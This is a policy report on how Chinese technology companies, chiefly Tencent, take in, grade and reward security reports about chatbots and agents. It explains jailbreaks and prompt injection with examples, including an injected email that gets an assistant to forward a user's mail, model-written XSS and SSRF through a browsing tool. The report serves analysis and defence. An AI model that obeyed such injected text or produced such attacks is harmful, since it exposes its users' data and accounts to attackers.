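# How Chinese technology companies take in and reward reports of flaws in large AI models

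## Background: response centres, white hats and flaws in large models

A security response centre (SRC) is a company's team and website for receiving, grading and rewarding reports of security flaws in its products. Large Chinese technology companies run such centres, and most of the reports come from outsiders. The Chinese industry calls these outsiders white hats, meaning hackers who look for flaws in order to report them. A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay for reports that meet its published rules. Tencent, which owns the messaging services WeChat and QQ, describes its centre's daily work as running the bounty, maintaining relations with bug hunters, watching for threats to its products and helping its developers fix flaws.

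The centres began by handling flaws in websites, phone apps and payment systems. The same companies now also offer chatbots and agents (programs in which a language model can act by calling other software). A user can talk a model into doing things it shouldn't, which was never possible with a login page, so the centres have had to decide which model failures count as security flaws.

### Why a company pays strangers

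A University of Edinburgh lecture lists three options for someone who finds a flaw: use it to attack, sell it or disclose it. Bounties pay people to disclose flaws, and the idea is older than the Chinese response centres. According to Trend Micro's *About TrendAI™ Zero Day Initiative™ (ZDI)*, that programme began in 2005 to pay researchers for privately reporting flaws to the affected vendor, when some in the industry regarded anyone who found flaws as a criminal.

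A bounty also lets a company draw on researchers worldwide as it needs them, for less than it would spend on full-time staff, according to Benincasa (2024) in *From Vegas to Chengdu*, a study of Chinese hacking published by ETH Zurich. The travel agency Ctrip gave Zhu (2017) much the same reason for using bounties in *Bounty platforms use 'white hat' hackers to prevent China's cyber attacks*. It was short of security staff, so it paid outsiders 3,000 yuan for a typical flaw and sometimes 8,000. It spent about one million yuan on them in 2016.

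Qi Xiangdong, who had a commercial interest because his company ran a bounty platform, told Zhu about another difficulty. White hats and criminals use the same skills, he said, and a company without a reporting channel may not be able to tell which is inside its systems. The prosecution described below supports his point.

A company can take reports through its own centre or through a platform that serves many companies. A company with its own centre writes the rules, judges each report, pays the white hat and deals with them directly. A platform registers white hats, vouches for them and passes their findings to the companies concerned. Some platforms charge for this. The American firm HackerOne takes a fee each time a client pays a bounty, but its Chinese counterpart, Butian, did not do so in 2017. Butian's director, Bai Jian, told Zhu that companies with little experience of security might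 stop trusting a platform that made money from them. Both platforms and response centres can also hold crowdsourced tests (*zhongce*), in which many white hats examine named products for a limited time under common rules.

The two arrangements overlap. Butian used the phrase "Security Response Center model" for its own service, in which client companies funded the cash awards. Tencent has its own centre but also made an agreement with HackerOne. SecurityWeek reported that HackerOne's more than 600,000 registered hackers could join Tencent's bounty programme and be paid through HackerOne, while Tencent alone decided the rewards.

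### WooYun, the company centres and the risk of prosecution

Organised white-hat reporting in China began largely in public. Fang Xiaodun, a former head of security at the search company Baidu, and Meng De founded the reporting site WooYun in May 2010. Members posted flaws they had found, with proof that the attack worked. Davidson (2016), in *Dark Times Ahead for Chinese White Hats*, compared the site to an online hackers' conference. One flaw that WooYun published in October 2015 would have exposed the data of 500 million users of the email provider NetEase, though Davidson found no evidence that criminals had used it. By 2016 the site had about 5,000 members. Companies that registered signed an agreement authorising testing.

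Tencent's centre opened in the same period. The revision history in *TSRC 漏洞处理和评分标准* (2025), Tencent's rules for handling and grading reports, dates the first edition to 30 October 2012. The centre is probably some months older, since the same document includes a ranking of white hats that starts on 20 May 2012. Tencent claims to have been the first company in China to set up a response centre. In the document, Tencent still thanks WooYun.org for help with the standard, so the public site and the company centre were not simply rivals.

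Others followed, including the security company Qihoo 360, which opened a centre in 2013, according to 360 Security Response Center's *About 360SRC*. When Soul (2021), a social app, issued its first grading standard on 11 August 2021, the format was settled enough that the standard's opening principles matched Tencent's almost sentence for sentence.

Commercial platforms developed over the same period. Qihoo 360 also launched Butian, in March 2013. Zhu calls it China's first bounty platform, but this is uncertain because WooYun's corporate members were also offering cash prizes by 2015, if not earlier. At a conference in March 2017, Qi said that Butian had 31,633 white hats and more than 4,000 registered companies, and had awarded nine million yuan since its launch. Vulbox was operating by 2016, when Davidson ranked it the second-largest Chinese reporting platform.

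The law governing all of this was uncertain. Lin and McFarland (2016), in *Are China's 'Ethical Hackers' Cyber Heroes or Criminals?*, reported that no Chinese statute dealt specifically with white hats or with the platforms. However, under Article 285 of the Criminal Law, a person who takes data from a computer system or illegally controls one faces a fine and up to three years in prison.

The case of Yuan Wei made this clear. He managed information security for a home-appliance retailer and looked for flaws on WooYun in his spare time. By his father's account, he found a flaw in the dating site Jiayuan on 3 December 2015 and reported it through WooYun the next morning. Within days Jiayuan had fixed it and thanked him. On 18 January 2016 its parent company told Beijing police that someone had stolen private information from more than 4,000 accounts in an attack that began on 3 December. Police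 detained Yuan on 8 March. Jiayuan's server logs for 3 December showed over 4,400 requests from 11 addresses, and an attacker had read 932 pieces of data. In October 2016 Yuan was still in custody, and it was still unresolved whether he was that attacker.

According to Lin and McFarland, WooYun sent Yuan's family proof that Jiayuan had authorised the testing, but this did not keep him out of jail. Jiayuan's chief executive said that WooYun had never passed on the finder's contact details, so the company could not know whether the man who reported the flaw was also the attacker. A company's own response centre solves this identification problem because white hats have accounts with the company. It does less to protect them from jail, since permission still covers only what the company regards as proper testing, and the company is the one that would call the police.

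WooYun shut down in July 2016, shortly after holding a convention on 8 and 9 July. Fang's social media account went quiet on 18 July, as Hong Kong Free Press (2016) reported, and the site went offline a day later. A notice on 20 July promised that it would return after an upgrade, but it never did. Davidson wrote that the authorities had detained around ten leading members, including Fang, and that Vulbox stopped accepting reports at about the same time. WooYun told journalists that the official investigation had nothing to do with Yuan's arrest.

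Company centres existed before the closure, and Tencent's was already four years old. The closure removed the best-known place where a white hat could make a flaw public without first asking the company concerned. The platforms that carried on were careful about the law. In China Daily's *Behind the veil of Chinese white-hat hackers* (2017), a Butian member describes regular consultations on where the legal boundaries lie. State rules have also covered the reporting of flaws since September 2021. Benincasa (2024), in *From World Champions to State Assets*, treats these rules as a channel to the security agencies.

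### What can fail in a chatbot

A message to a chatbot passes through several pieces of software on the way to an answer, though the user sees what looks like a single program. These pieces fail in different ways. One example of such a system is an assistant that can open web pages and read the user's mail.

The user types a question into a web page or an app. The company's servers check who the user is, fetch the earlier conversation and put the operator's hidden instructions for the model (the system prompt) in front of it. The model is a large statistical program that continues a text one fragment, or token, at a time. It receives the instructions, the conversation and the question as one long text and produces a continuation. This is often an answer, but it may also be a request to use a tool, for example to open a web address or search the mailbox. The surrounding software then carries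 out the request, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. Finally, the web page turns the answer into headings, links and pictures.

A system flaw is a weakness in the software around a model that lets an attacker reach data, accounts, servers or tools. For example, if the servers never compare account numbers, anyone who edits a number in a request can read a stranger's conversations. System flaws also occur in the shared programs that companies use to build and run models. Tencent lists several from 2025 on its response centre's website, including flaws in vLLM, which serves models to users, and LLaMA-Factory, which developers use to train them. Both let an attacker run their own code on the machine.

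Two old kinds of web flaw take new forms in chatbots. Cross-site scripting (XSS) makes a victim's browser run an attacker's code inside a trusted site. If a chatbot's page displays answers without first making any code in them harmless, an attacker can get the model to write a small script, share the conversation, and collect the login of everyone who opens it. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) makes a company's server fetch an address the attacker chooses, often inside the company's private network. In a chatbot, the weak point is the tool that opens web pages. An attacker who can't reach an internal administration page can ask the chatbot to summarise it, and the server, which does have access, fetches the page.

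In a content flaw, by contrast, the harm lies in the model's output, such as instructions for making a poison or text that the law bans. No data has leaked, and every server has worked as intended.

The remaining two terms describe ways of attacking the model. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce output its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a user who is refused a recipe for poison might ask for it again as dialogue for a chemist in a novel. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. For example, a stranger might email the user a line telling the assistant to forward the latest messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant forwards the messages. This can work because the model receives the email in the same stream of text as the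 operator's instructions, and nothing in that stream firmly separates instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

People use the two terms loosely, and they overlap. Usually, though, the person who types a jailbreak wants the forbidden answer, while the victim of an injection doesn't know it is there. Neither term determines whether the result is a system flaw or a content flaw. An injection that makes the assistant swear produces bad text, whereas the one in the email reaches private data through a tool. A company that writes rules for such reports therefore has to choose whether to sort them by attack method or by damage.

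### Faults that do not repeat

With most ordinary software flaws, the same request to the same server brings the same result, and response centres have built their rules on this. Tencent's English-language *Bounty Policy* (2025) rules out a reward when a report lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem. Its Chinese standard grades a report no higher than medium unless it includes an attack that works "stably". For SSRF, Tencent keeps a test page with a secret token inside its network, and a white hat can prove the flaw exists by producing the token.

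A chatbot's answers are harder to reproduce. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. One different draw near the beginning can turn a compliant answer into a refusal. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but users of a chatbot app generally can't. The company may also change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters after a flaw is reported and before somebody checks it.

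Suppose an injection works one time in ten. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, a reviewer who tries *n* times has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of seeing it work at least once. With five attempts that chance is 41 per cent, so an honest report would look false more often than not. Reaching 95 per cent takes 29 attempts. The flaw is still serious, because an attacker who sends the email to ten thousand users of the assistant can expect about a thousand successes.

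Tencent's standard sets no success rate or number of attempts at which a fault counts as stable. Its closest rule covers attacks that depend on guessing, such as guessing a verification code of six or more digits. Tencent downgrades or ignores these if the white hat can't reproduce them reliably in a short time. The rule makes sense for codes, where a low success rate usually means a weak attack, but it fits models badly because an attacker can try again by sending one more message.

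Sometimes a white hat can get around the difficulty by demonstrating the part of the flaw that is repeatable. In the XSS example, the model may write the script only occasionally, but the page always fails to make it harmless, and a report can demonstrate that failure separately. A jailbreak has no such repeatable part, because the flaw lies entirely in the model's answer, which varies.

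## Which companies take reports on AI products, and how a report is handled

Someone who finds a flaw in a Chinese chatbot first needs to know whether the company behind it accepts such reports. The company's response centre may list the chatbot among the products it covers, or it may have only general rules, written for websites and apps, that don't make clear whether the chatbot is included. This affects both the reward and permission to test, which often extends only to listed products.

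### Companies and their channels

Tencent is the clearest about which AI products it takes reports on. Version 3.5 of its standard, in force since 27 June 2025, sorts products into core, key and other. The core list covers functions that can affect most of Tencent's users, and it begins with the chatbot Yuanbao and the agent-building tool Yuanqi, ahead of WeChat. Tencent Cloud's computing, storage, network and security services are also core products, but its AI and big-data services are only key products, so a flaw in Yuanbao ranks above the same flaw in the AI services that Tencent sells to other firms. Even for core products, Tencent does not currently accept reports about what a model says.

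Version 3.5 was still current on 28 July 2026. Tencent's English policy, updated on 24 November 2025, also counts Yuanbao and Yuanqi as core. An English standard from August 2019 is still online, but Tencent has marked it invalid.

Alibaba takes reports through its own response centre (ASRC) and a bounty programme on HackerOne. The HackerOne policy dates from 7 July 2023, had not changed by late May 2026, and does not name any AI products. Its top tier covers anything related to buyers, sellers, trades and shops, and only listed targets qualify. The list of targets is separate from the policy, so it could still include an AI service. Alibaba directs reports about its open-source projects on GitHub to ASRC instead, which probably includes code published with Qwen, its family of openly released models. We have not read ASRC's own rules, which may name AI products that the HackerOne policy does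 not.

There is less evidence about ByteDance, which makes the Doubao models. Volcano Engine's *生成式AI安全白皮书* (2025), a white paper on generative AI security from ByteDance's cloud arm, mentions a reward programme for white-hat hackers around the world but doesn't give its scope or say where to send reports. The programme appears in a passage on AI infrastructure, next to attack drills on the cloud platform. For the models themselves, Volcano Engine describes testing by an in-house attack team. The programme may therefore cover the servers that run Doubao but not Doubao's behaviour, though one line in a white paper isn't enough to be sure.

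The Huawei channel we know of is for MindStudio, the company's toolkit for building AI software. MindStudio has coordinators for security flaws, and people report flaws by filing issues, which are entries in the project's problem tracker. We have not read the rules of Huawei's company-wide security team.

Most of the evidence on DeepSeek and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, comes from outside reviewers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published a table of what seven AI developers offered outsiders who look for flaws in their models. The entry is "None" for DeepSeek and Zhipu, and also for xAI, Elon Musk's American company, so the gap was not unique to China.

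The table covers only bounties and similar schemes for model flaws, so a company marked "None" may still read security reports. DeepSeek evidently invites them. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) assessed DeepSeek's openness in December 2025 and found a "report a vulnerability" button on its website that leads to a security email address. CRFM found no policy on how DeepSeek handles reports, so it is unclear what happens to them after they are sent.

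DeepSeek scored zero on all four of Stanford's measures in this area: a bounty, a process for disclosing model flaws, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a procedure for reporting security incidents. The zeros reflect a lack of published information, and a developer could earn the bounty point by stating that it had no bounty. The zero for legal protection reflects more than missing information, since DeepSeek's terms of use forbid anyone to "probe, scan, or test vulnerabilities" in its systems without permission. A good-faith researcher who tests DeepSeek's servers and then reports a flaw may be admitting to a breach of those terms.

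Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* has the same four zeros, each with the remark "No information provided". Yet Alibaba does have a bounty, and on HackerOne it promises not to sue white hats who follow its rules. Both can be true because Stanford asked whether a bounty covered the model, Qwen 3. Either Alibaba had not publicly extended its bounty to Qwen, or it had done so somewhere Stanford did not look, such as ASRC's rules.

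The remaining companies are Baidu, Ant Group (which runs the payment service Alipay), Qihoo 360, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. We have not read their rules on AI products, so we cannot say which reports they accept.

| Company | Known channel for reports | AI products named in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Own response centre | Yes, Yuanbao and Yuanqi |
| Huawei | Issue tracker for MindStudio | Only that toolkit; company-wide rules unread |
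| Alibaba | Own response centre; HackerOne | Not in the HackerOne policy; ASRC rules unread |
| ByteDance | Reward programme at Volcano Engine | Scope unknown |
| DeepSeek | Security email address | No policy found |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None found; own pages unread | No model bounty found in July 2025 |
| Qihoo 360 | Own response centre | Unread |
| Baidu, Ant Group, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Unread | Unread |

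### From submission to repair at Tencent

Suppose a white hat discovers that Yuanbao's website runs code hidden in a shared conversation, the XSS flaw described earlier. Under Tencent's standard, the white hat creates an account on the response centre's site and files a ticket, which starts with the status "awaiting review". Within one working day, the centre's staff acknowledge the ticket and begin assessing it.

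The next deadline depends on the product and the type of flaw. For core products such as Yuanbao, the staff promise to judge and score a report within three working days, however minor the flaw. The same limit applies to severe flaws in any product. Tencent's examples include running commands on a server remotely, reading any file on it, SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input, and server-side request forgery (SSRF) that lets the attacker see everything the server fetched. All other reports, such as one about a minor flaw in a Tencent Cloud AI service, can take up to seven working days, though a white hat who thinks one is urgent may message the reviewers on QQ.

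The product team then repairs the flaw. Tencent's usual repair times are 24 hours for critical and high-risk flaws, three working days for medium ones and seven working days for low ones. Software on users' own devices has no fixed time because the repair has to wait for a new release. Tencent can fix Yuanbao's website on its own servers, but a flaw in the Android or iOS app may need an update that users have to install.

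If the repair period starts when the verdict arrives, a serious flaw in Yuanbao's website should be fixed about four working days after submission, and a low-risk flaw in a lesser product after fourteen. The standard doesn't specify when the verdict and repair periods start. It describes the repair times as typical and dependent on the difficulty of the work, and it sets no consequence for missing them, so a white hat can't hold Tencent to them. It also sets no separate time for changes to a model, which could take much longer than changes to a web page if they require new training.

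Once the ticket is marked "repaired", the white hat can test again and either confirm the repair or object to it. If the flaw is still there, it counts as a new report and earns a new score, which gives white hats a reason to re-check. Re-checking works better for repeatable flaws such as the XSS example than for faults in a model's behaviour, which may not show up again even if nobody has repaired them.

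Each month the centre publishes a notice that thanks the previous month's reporters and explains how it handled their reports. It also writes up some instructive cases on its website, if the reporters agree.

Staff can also close a ticket as "ignored", but they must give a reason in the comments. Usually they have decided that the report describes an ordinary bug rather than a security flaw, so they tell the product team, which decides whether to change anything. Sometimes a change to the product has already removed the flaw. Tencent's FAQ says it "absolutely" does not ignore reports and then quietly repair the flaws. But a white hat who sees an ignored fault disappear a month later can't easily tell whether the company quietly repaired a security flaw or fixed an ordinary bug. This is even harder to tell with chatbots, because a new version of the model can remove a fault even if nobody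 has read the report.

### Proof, limits and disputes

Tencent's reviewers expect a written description, screenshots, the steps of the test, and the exact interface and parameters at fault. For flaws in apps and other client software, they also ask for working attack code, a video and an analysis of the cause. They reject the output of automated scanners if the white hat has not demonstrated any harm. If a report is incomplete, the white hat can avoid a downgrade by supplying what is missing within five working days after the scoring. Explanations sent after that do not change the score.

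A report containing only a password or secret key, with no account of where it came from, also risks a downgrade or no score. This rule happens to suit chatbots, because a model can invent a string that looks exactly like a real key. A screenshot of a key in a chatbot's answer therefore proves very little. The white hat needs to show that the key gives access to something or trace how it reached the model, without breaking the limits on testing.

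Those limits are strictest for other people's data. Tencent's English policy restricts white hats to their own test accounts unless another user has given written consent in advance. It immediately disqualifies anyone who looks at other users' private information, sends spam or overloads a service. Testers get no special access, but they can register ordinary QQ or WeChat accounts, so a white hat could use two of them to act as both attacker and victim in the shared-conversation example.

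The Chinese standard is more specific about technique:

- To prove an SQL injection, a white hat may read the first two characters of the first field in the current table, but may not use the flaw to collect user data.
- For XSS code that stays on a page, Tencent recommends printing a message in the browser's developer console. It advises against code that breaks the page or waits to run unseen in someone else's browser.
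- A white hat testing for SSRF may not scan the internal network.

Testers must also follow two separate codes of conduct, one shared by response centres across the industry and one of Tencent's own.

The demand for proof can conflict with the limits on testing. Tencent normally rates a data leak as high-risk only if it involves at least three kinds of sensitive information and more than 10,000 affected records. A white hat therefore has to give credible evidence of the leak's size without collecting the records, and the standard includes no method for doing so. In the Jiayuan case, the company went to the police over a much smaller leak.

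Only the first person to report a flaw earns a score. Several flaws of the same type in one product, or several that an attacker exploits in similar ways, normally count as one, although Tencent may increase the reward. This could matter a great deal for chatbots, where a white hat can reword one attack in dozens of ways. Under the English policy, Tencent decides who was first and need not show later reporters the earlier report, so a white hat whose report is ruled a duplicate has little evidence for disputing that decision.

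White hats who disagree with a grade can contact the reviewers or email the centre. The Chinese standard provides for no outside arbiter and gives the centre the final say on what its rules mean. The English policy likewise leaves the grade, the scope and the reward to the security team's "sole discretion". People who threaten or insult the staff, or spread made-up stories about the centre, can lose their account and their reward, including money already paid.

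### How other companies reused the rules

Much of this procedure also appears in Soul's 2021 standard. Soul's opening principles and ticket statuses are nearly identical to Tencent's, and its stages and repair times (24 hours, three working days and seven working days) are the same. In its answers to common questions, Soul also denies making quiet repairs, as Tencent does. Both companies quote the same proverb about teaching people to fish when they advise white hats to publish general lessons and leave out product names.

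Soul almost certainly adapted a few passages from Tencent, because they fit Soul badly. Tencent, which publishes games, rewards tips about cheating tools that upset the balance of play. Soul is a social app, but its version refers to cheating tools that upset the product's "functional balance". Soul also offers a bonus for critical flaws in its "key" business, which is a tier at Tencent, while Soul divides its own products into core, ordinary and edge.

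Soul makes two promises to white hats that Tencent's current standard does not. It promises a verdict on every report within three working days. In a dispute, it promises to put the reporter's lawful interests first and, if necessary, to bring in outsiders to help decide. Tencent has revised its rules five times since Soul's standard appeared, so Soul may have kept these clauses from an older Tencent edition, or it may have written them itself.

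The video service iQiyi may be another case. An English summary of its policy, in force from January 2021, lists similar opening commitments, including dedicated staff for every report, rewards for responsible disclosure and condemnation of malicious use. Many companies would make these promises without copying anyone, so this is much weaker evidence than Soul's misplaced mention of cheating tools.

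The spread of the template is weak evidence that companies take reports on AI products. Soul's core list in 2021 included only its app and the app's overseas version. Companies that borrowed Tencent's rules then would have had to decide for themselves later whether to add a chatbot.

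## Which flaws are accepted and which are refused

The seventh item on Tencent's list of reports that earn no score covers AI. Tencent does not currently accept reports of content risks that did not come from an information security flaw. Its example is coaxing a model into improper speech. The item also excludes issues related to a model's prompts and the content of its responses.

Tencent did not record this exclusion in its revision history, so its starting date is uncertain. It most likely began in June 2024 or March 2025, when Tencent revised the part of the standard that contains the list. It could also have begun with the current edition on 27 June 2025, although the changes logged for that edition concern other things, such as high-risk grades and games. The exclusion applies "for now", but it was still in force on 28 July 2026, at least thirteen months after it began.

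Tencent's English policy does not mention the exclusion. It lists 23 kinds of out-of-scope report, none of which concerns model prompts or responses. It does require every report to demonstrate a security impact, which most jailbreaks would probably fail to do. But a security researcher who reads only the English policy could easily spend a week on a jailbreak of Yuanbao before learning of the exclusion.

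### How far Tencent's exclusion reaches

Tencent's wording about prompts and responses is ambiguous. In the Chinese sentence, the phrase "not caused by an information security flaw" comes before the content risks, and it isn't clear whether it also limits what follows. If it does, Tencent refuses only reports in which the model produced bad text and nothing else went wrong. If it doesn't, Tencent could refuse any report that involves a prompt or a response, which for a chatbot is nearly all of them.

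The narrower reading fits the rest of the standard better. When several flaws depend on one another, Tencent scores them together by the worst result they can produce. A prompt that leads to command execution on a server should therefore count as command execution.

The wording also resembles OpenAI's early bounty rules. According to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, those rules excluded most prompt and response issues "unless they have a direct, verifiable security impact" on a covered service. Tencent may have adapted this rule and left out the exception that would have settled the question. Without it, a white hat can't rely on either reading.

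### One assistant, four outcomes

Suppose a white hat gets four different things out of a web-browsing assistant on Yuanbao's website.

On either reading, Tencent refuses reports that the assistant has written banned text, however dangerous the text is. Tencent separately rewards "security intelligence", which includes new attack techniques that help it defend against high-risk damage. Its examples are new kinds of server backdoor and new ways of flooding a service with traffic. A new injection technique might fit that description, but a new way of making a model swear almost certainly would not.

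It is unclear whether Tencent would accept a report that the assistant reveals its hidden instructions. The instructions are a prompt and they appear in a response, so the exclusion seems to cover them. But Tencent also grades information leaks, and the instructions might contain something worth protecting. Correct passwords for internal accounts count as a low-risk leak, while internal addresses and "meaningless" API keys (the codes that programs use to identify themselves) count for nothing. Instructions about tone and formatting would presumably earn nothing either. Under its bounty rules, Google (2023) accepts extracted instructions only when they contain sensitive information, but Tencent has no such rule.

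If the assistant's output runs as code in another user's browser, the report should qualify as cross-site scripting (XSS). Code that runs only in the white hat's own browser is "self-XSS", which normally earns nothing, though Tencent may rate it low risk if it could spread. If the victim only has to open a link to a shared conversation, Tencent counts that as low interaction, which favors a higher rating. Tencent normally rates stored XSS, in which the code stays on the page for later visitors, as medium risk. It rates stored XSS as high risk in certain products, such as QQ Mail, when it spreads easily and could affect many users. Yuanbao isn't among the named products, but they may only be examples. XSS in core client software is also high risk if it exposes sensitive information, a category that would fit Yuanbao's apps better than its website.

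A report that the assistant fetched an address inside Tencent's network should qualify as SSRF. Tencent gives no score for SSRF that can't reach its intranet. That could rule out many chatbot reports, since a company may run the browsing tool on separate machines with no route to the intranet.

For requests that do get in, the grade depends on how much of the fetched page comes back. On a scale of one to ten, Tencent gives three points if nothing comes back and four if only images do, both medium. Partial text earns six points and full text seven, both high. Tencent lowers the grade if the white hat can reach its test page only by domain name or only by numerical address. It scores every SSRF as if it were in a key product, so Yuanbao's place on the core list doesn't raise the score.

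This scale is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot often returns a summary, while Tencent's example of partial text is a limit on the number of characters. A white hat who gets the assistant to repeat the secret token on the test page has a better claim to the higher score, since the model could not have guessed the token.

### System flaws that start with a conversation

Security staff at Baidu have divided flaws much as Tencent does. The clearest example is in *LLM应用安全探索*, slides on the security of language-model applications by Gao Lei (高磊) for an event held by Qihoo 360. Gao works on the team that attacks Baidu's own systems to find weaknesses. The slides are undated, but their timeline of AI laws ends in 2024.

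Gao put two lists of risks side by side. One, on content compliance, covers prompts that break the rules and output that is illegal, discriminatory or extremist. The other is the list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance. It includes prompt injection, excessive agency (giving a model more power than it needs) and improper output handling, in which other software uses the model's output without checking it.

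However, the OWASP list is a poor guide to what a response centre will accept, because it also includes misinformation, which Tencent would refuse, and leaked system prompts, which Tencent might refuse.

Gao's main complaint was that the usual tests concentrate on content. Testers rely on a large stock of old prompts, mostly about compliance, and examine the model while ignoring the system connected to it. Gao traced the system flaws to two mistakes: other software wrongly trusts what the model produces, or developers give the model permissions it shouldn't have. The slides name these results:

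- XSS that steals a user's login, either through a shared chat or through a planted web page that the AI's crawler picks up
- cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which an attacker's page makes a victim's browser send a request the victim never intended
- SSRF that reaches the internal network
- command execution that lets an attacker into the provider's internal network
- access to data that belongs to other users

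Gao also explained that testers miss such flaws because the model may refuse or change the test input, so a weakness in the software never shows up in an ordinary conversation. Baidu's team uses an automated platform to find phrasings that the model tends to accept, then reuses them to test the software behind the model. This is close to jailbreaking, but the team does it only to reach an ordinary web flaw. Under Tencent's rule on linked flaws, the web flaw would determine the score.

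Qihoo 360 had similar findings when it audited open-source AI software. Its report on security flaws in large models, *大模型安全漏洞报告*, describes nearly 40 flaws that the company discovered and lists 35 of them. Fifteen of those listed could let an attacker run code on the machine remotely. None of the 35 is a jailbreak, partly because 360 was auditing source code, so the list is weak evidence about what 360 would accept for its own chatbot.

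One of 360's cases involves PandasAI, a program that lets people query their data in ordinary language. A model turns the question into a database command, which the program runs without checking. An attacker could word a question so that the command read and wrote important files, and could then run code on the server. 360 filed this under SQL injection even though the attack starts with a prompt. If Tencent's exclusion covered everything related to prompts, Tencent would have to refuse a report of the same flaw in one of its own products.

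### When running code is the intended behaviour

Two public records on DeepSeek show that people may disagree about whether anything is wrong even when code has been shown to run. Both are in the CVE system, an international catalogue that gives each published flaw its own number.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025) concerns a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw in DeepSeek R1 through V3.1. The finder ran JavaScript on a separate DeepSeek domain whose name begins with "run-html". The record is tagged "disputed", with a note that some third parties consider this intended behaviour.

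The domain's name supports the note that this behaviour is intended. If DeepSeek built the domain to run the web pages that its model writes for users, then running code is its whole purpose. Browsers keep different domains apart, so code on this one normally couldn't read a user's login for the chat site. That argument would fail if the code could escape this isolation, but the record describes no escape. The American cybersecurity agency CISA still scored the flaw 8.8 out of 10, on the assumption that an attacker could seriously damage the secrecy and integrity of data. That score is hard to reconcile with the note.

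Tencent gives no score when a product behaves as its designers expected. It would probably refuse the same report about Yuanbao unless the white hat showed that the code could reach something outside its own domain.

The second record, CVE-2025-63872, dates from 2 December 2025. According to cvelogic's *deepseek CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List*, DeepSeek V3.2 allowed JavaScript to run through SVG content that the model generated. SVG is a text-based image format that can contain code. This flaw has the lower score, 6.1, even though "intended behaviour" is a weaker defence here, because someone who asks for a picture doesn't expect it to run a program.

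The one-sentence entry leaves out whose browser ran the code and on which domain. If the code ran only for the person who asked for the picture, Tencent would treat the flaw as self-XSS. If it also ran for anyone who opened a shared conversation, the flaw would be the same kind as the XSS in the Yuanbao example.

Both records list the model as the affected product, although the fault probably lies in the web pages that display or run its output. Someone who downloads V3.2 and uses it through different software may not have the flaw. A CVE number doesn't mean DeepSeek accepted the report, and neither record mentions a response from the company.

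360 described a similar dispute over Ray, a framework for spreading a computing job across many machines. Anyone who can reach a group of machines running Ray can run code on all of them without logging in. Ray's developers replied that Ray is meant to run code remotely and that users must keep it on an isolated network. 360 disagreed because attackers were already getting into such systems through the browsers of people who had opened a malicious page. Intended behaviour can still leave users open to attack, and Tencent's rule on expected design makes no exception for such cases.

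### What is known about other companies

There is much less evidence on other companies, because the acceptance rules of Alibaba's own centre, Baidu and ByteDance were not read for this report. The table of contents of a white paper on generative AI from ByteDance's Volcano Engine lists regulatory compliance, data privacy and AI security as separate risks. This suggests that ByteDance might also treat content as a separate problem, but it doesn't show which flaw reports the company accepts.

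Ant Group runs a public bounty programme on the platform YesWeHack and promises to assign dedicated staff to every report. We have also not read its terms for AI flaws.

Kingsoft Office's *金山办公安全应急响应中心安全漏洞处理和评分标准* (2022), the grading rules of the company behind the WPS office programs, took effect in April 2022. Like Soul's rules, they predate the release of ChatGPT, so if they don't mention chatbots, that doesn't mean Kingsoft decided to accept or refuse reports about them. Kingsoft may have issued a newer edition since.

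Companies could also pay for reports of jailbreaks or prompt injection temporarily without changing their general rules. Tencent lets product teams offer extra rewards for a particular event, under rules the teams publish beforehand. The Yuanbao team could use such an event to reward jailbreak reports while the exclusion stayed in place, though there is no evidence that it has.

Ant has put money into a contest that rewarded defences rather than reports of flaws. PR Newswire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2024 Launched with Over $75,000 in Prizes* (2024) announced the competition, which Ant co-hosted and which was open to white hats. Its two tracks covered protecting image generators and detecting doctored financial documents, so a white hat could not have entered a jailbreak for one of Ant's products.

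Tencent may also refuse reports sent through its ordinary channel if they concern a system that is in a crowdsourced test, or a type of flaw that it is already clearing up across its products.

### Should content flaws count?

The best argument for excluding content flaws is that nobody can repair them in the usual way. According to BestHub's copy of the early OpenAI rules, model safety problems are not separate, fixable bugs, and addressing them often takes extensive research. Tencent's usual 24 hours for a serious flaw makes sense when a developer can change a few lines of code. But a developer may only be able to block one wording of a jailbreak, and the white hat can come back the next day with another.

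CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, published a vulnerability note on two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' AI services. This shows that an established security body is willing to treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability, but it isn't obvious which company should pay for a jailbreak that works on all of them.

Providers also have a reason to leave reports about content to other staff. Gao's slides include a requirement that at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output be acceptable. That standard allows for some bad answers, so the provider's task is to keep them rare and, when it finds illegal output, to correct the model and tell the authorities. The people responsible for this need broad samples more than they need one clever prompt. The Russian company Yandex makes a similar separation in *AI / ML Security*, a bounty for its AI products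 that excludes ethical issues. This argument supports sending the report to a different team, but that team could still pay for it.

0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, a programme backed by Mozilla, grades content flaws, which weakens the argument that they are impossible to grade. It offers $500 for a single unsafe answer that it can reproduce on an unmodified model, and more for attacks that work on models from different providers. However, 0DIN turns these reports into tests and findings for its customers, so it benefits even if nobody fixes the model. A response centre pays mainly so that its own company can make repairs, and it would get less from the same report.

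The main objection to the exclusion is that it could rule out reports of harmful attacks on agents. In the earlier example of the email assistant, the attack consists only of text in a prompt, but it lets the attacker steal mail. Under the broad reading of its rule, Tencent could refuse a report of this attack. Yet Tencent gives CSRF a medium grade when it affects important operations, and the two attacks are similar. In both, an outsider gets the victim's own software to act with the victim's authority, so it would be odd to accept one and refuse the other.

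360 also said that attackers used to aim for code execution because it gave them full control of a machine, but may not need it against AI applications. An application may already be able to read files, search the web and run code, so an attacker may only need to steer it. 360 cited a demonstration at the 2024 Black Hat security conference in which researchers took control of Microsoft's Copilot assistant by sending the victim a malicious email or office file.

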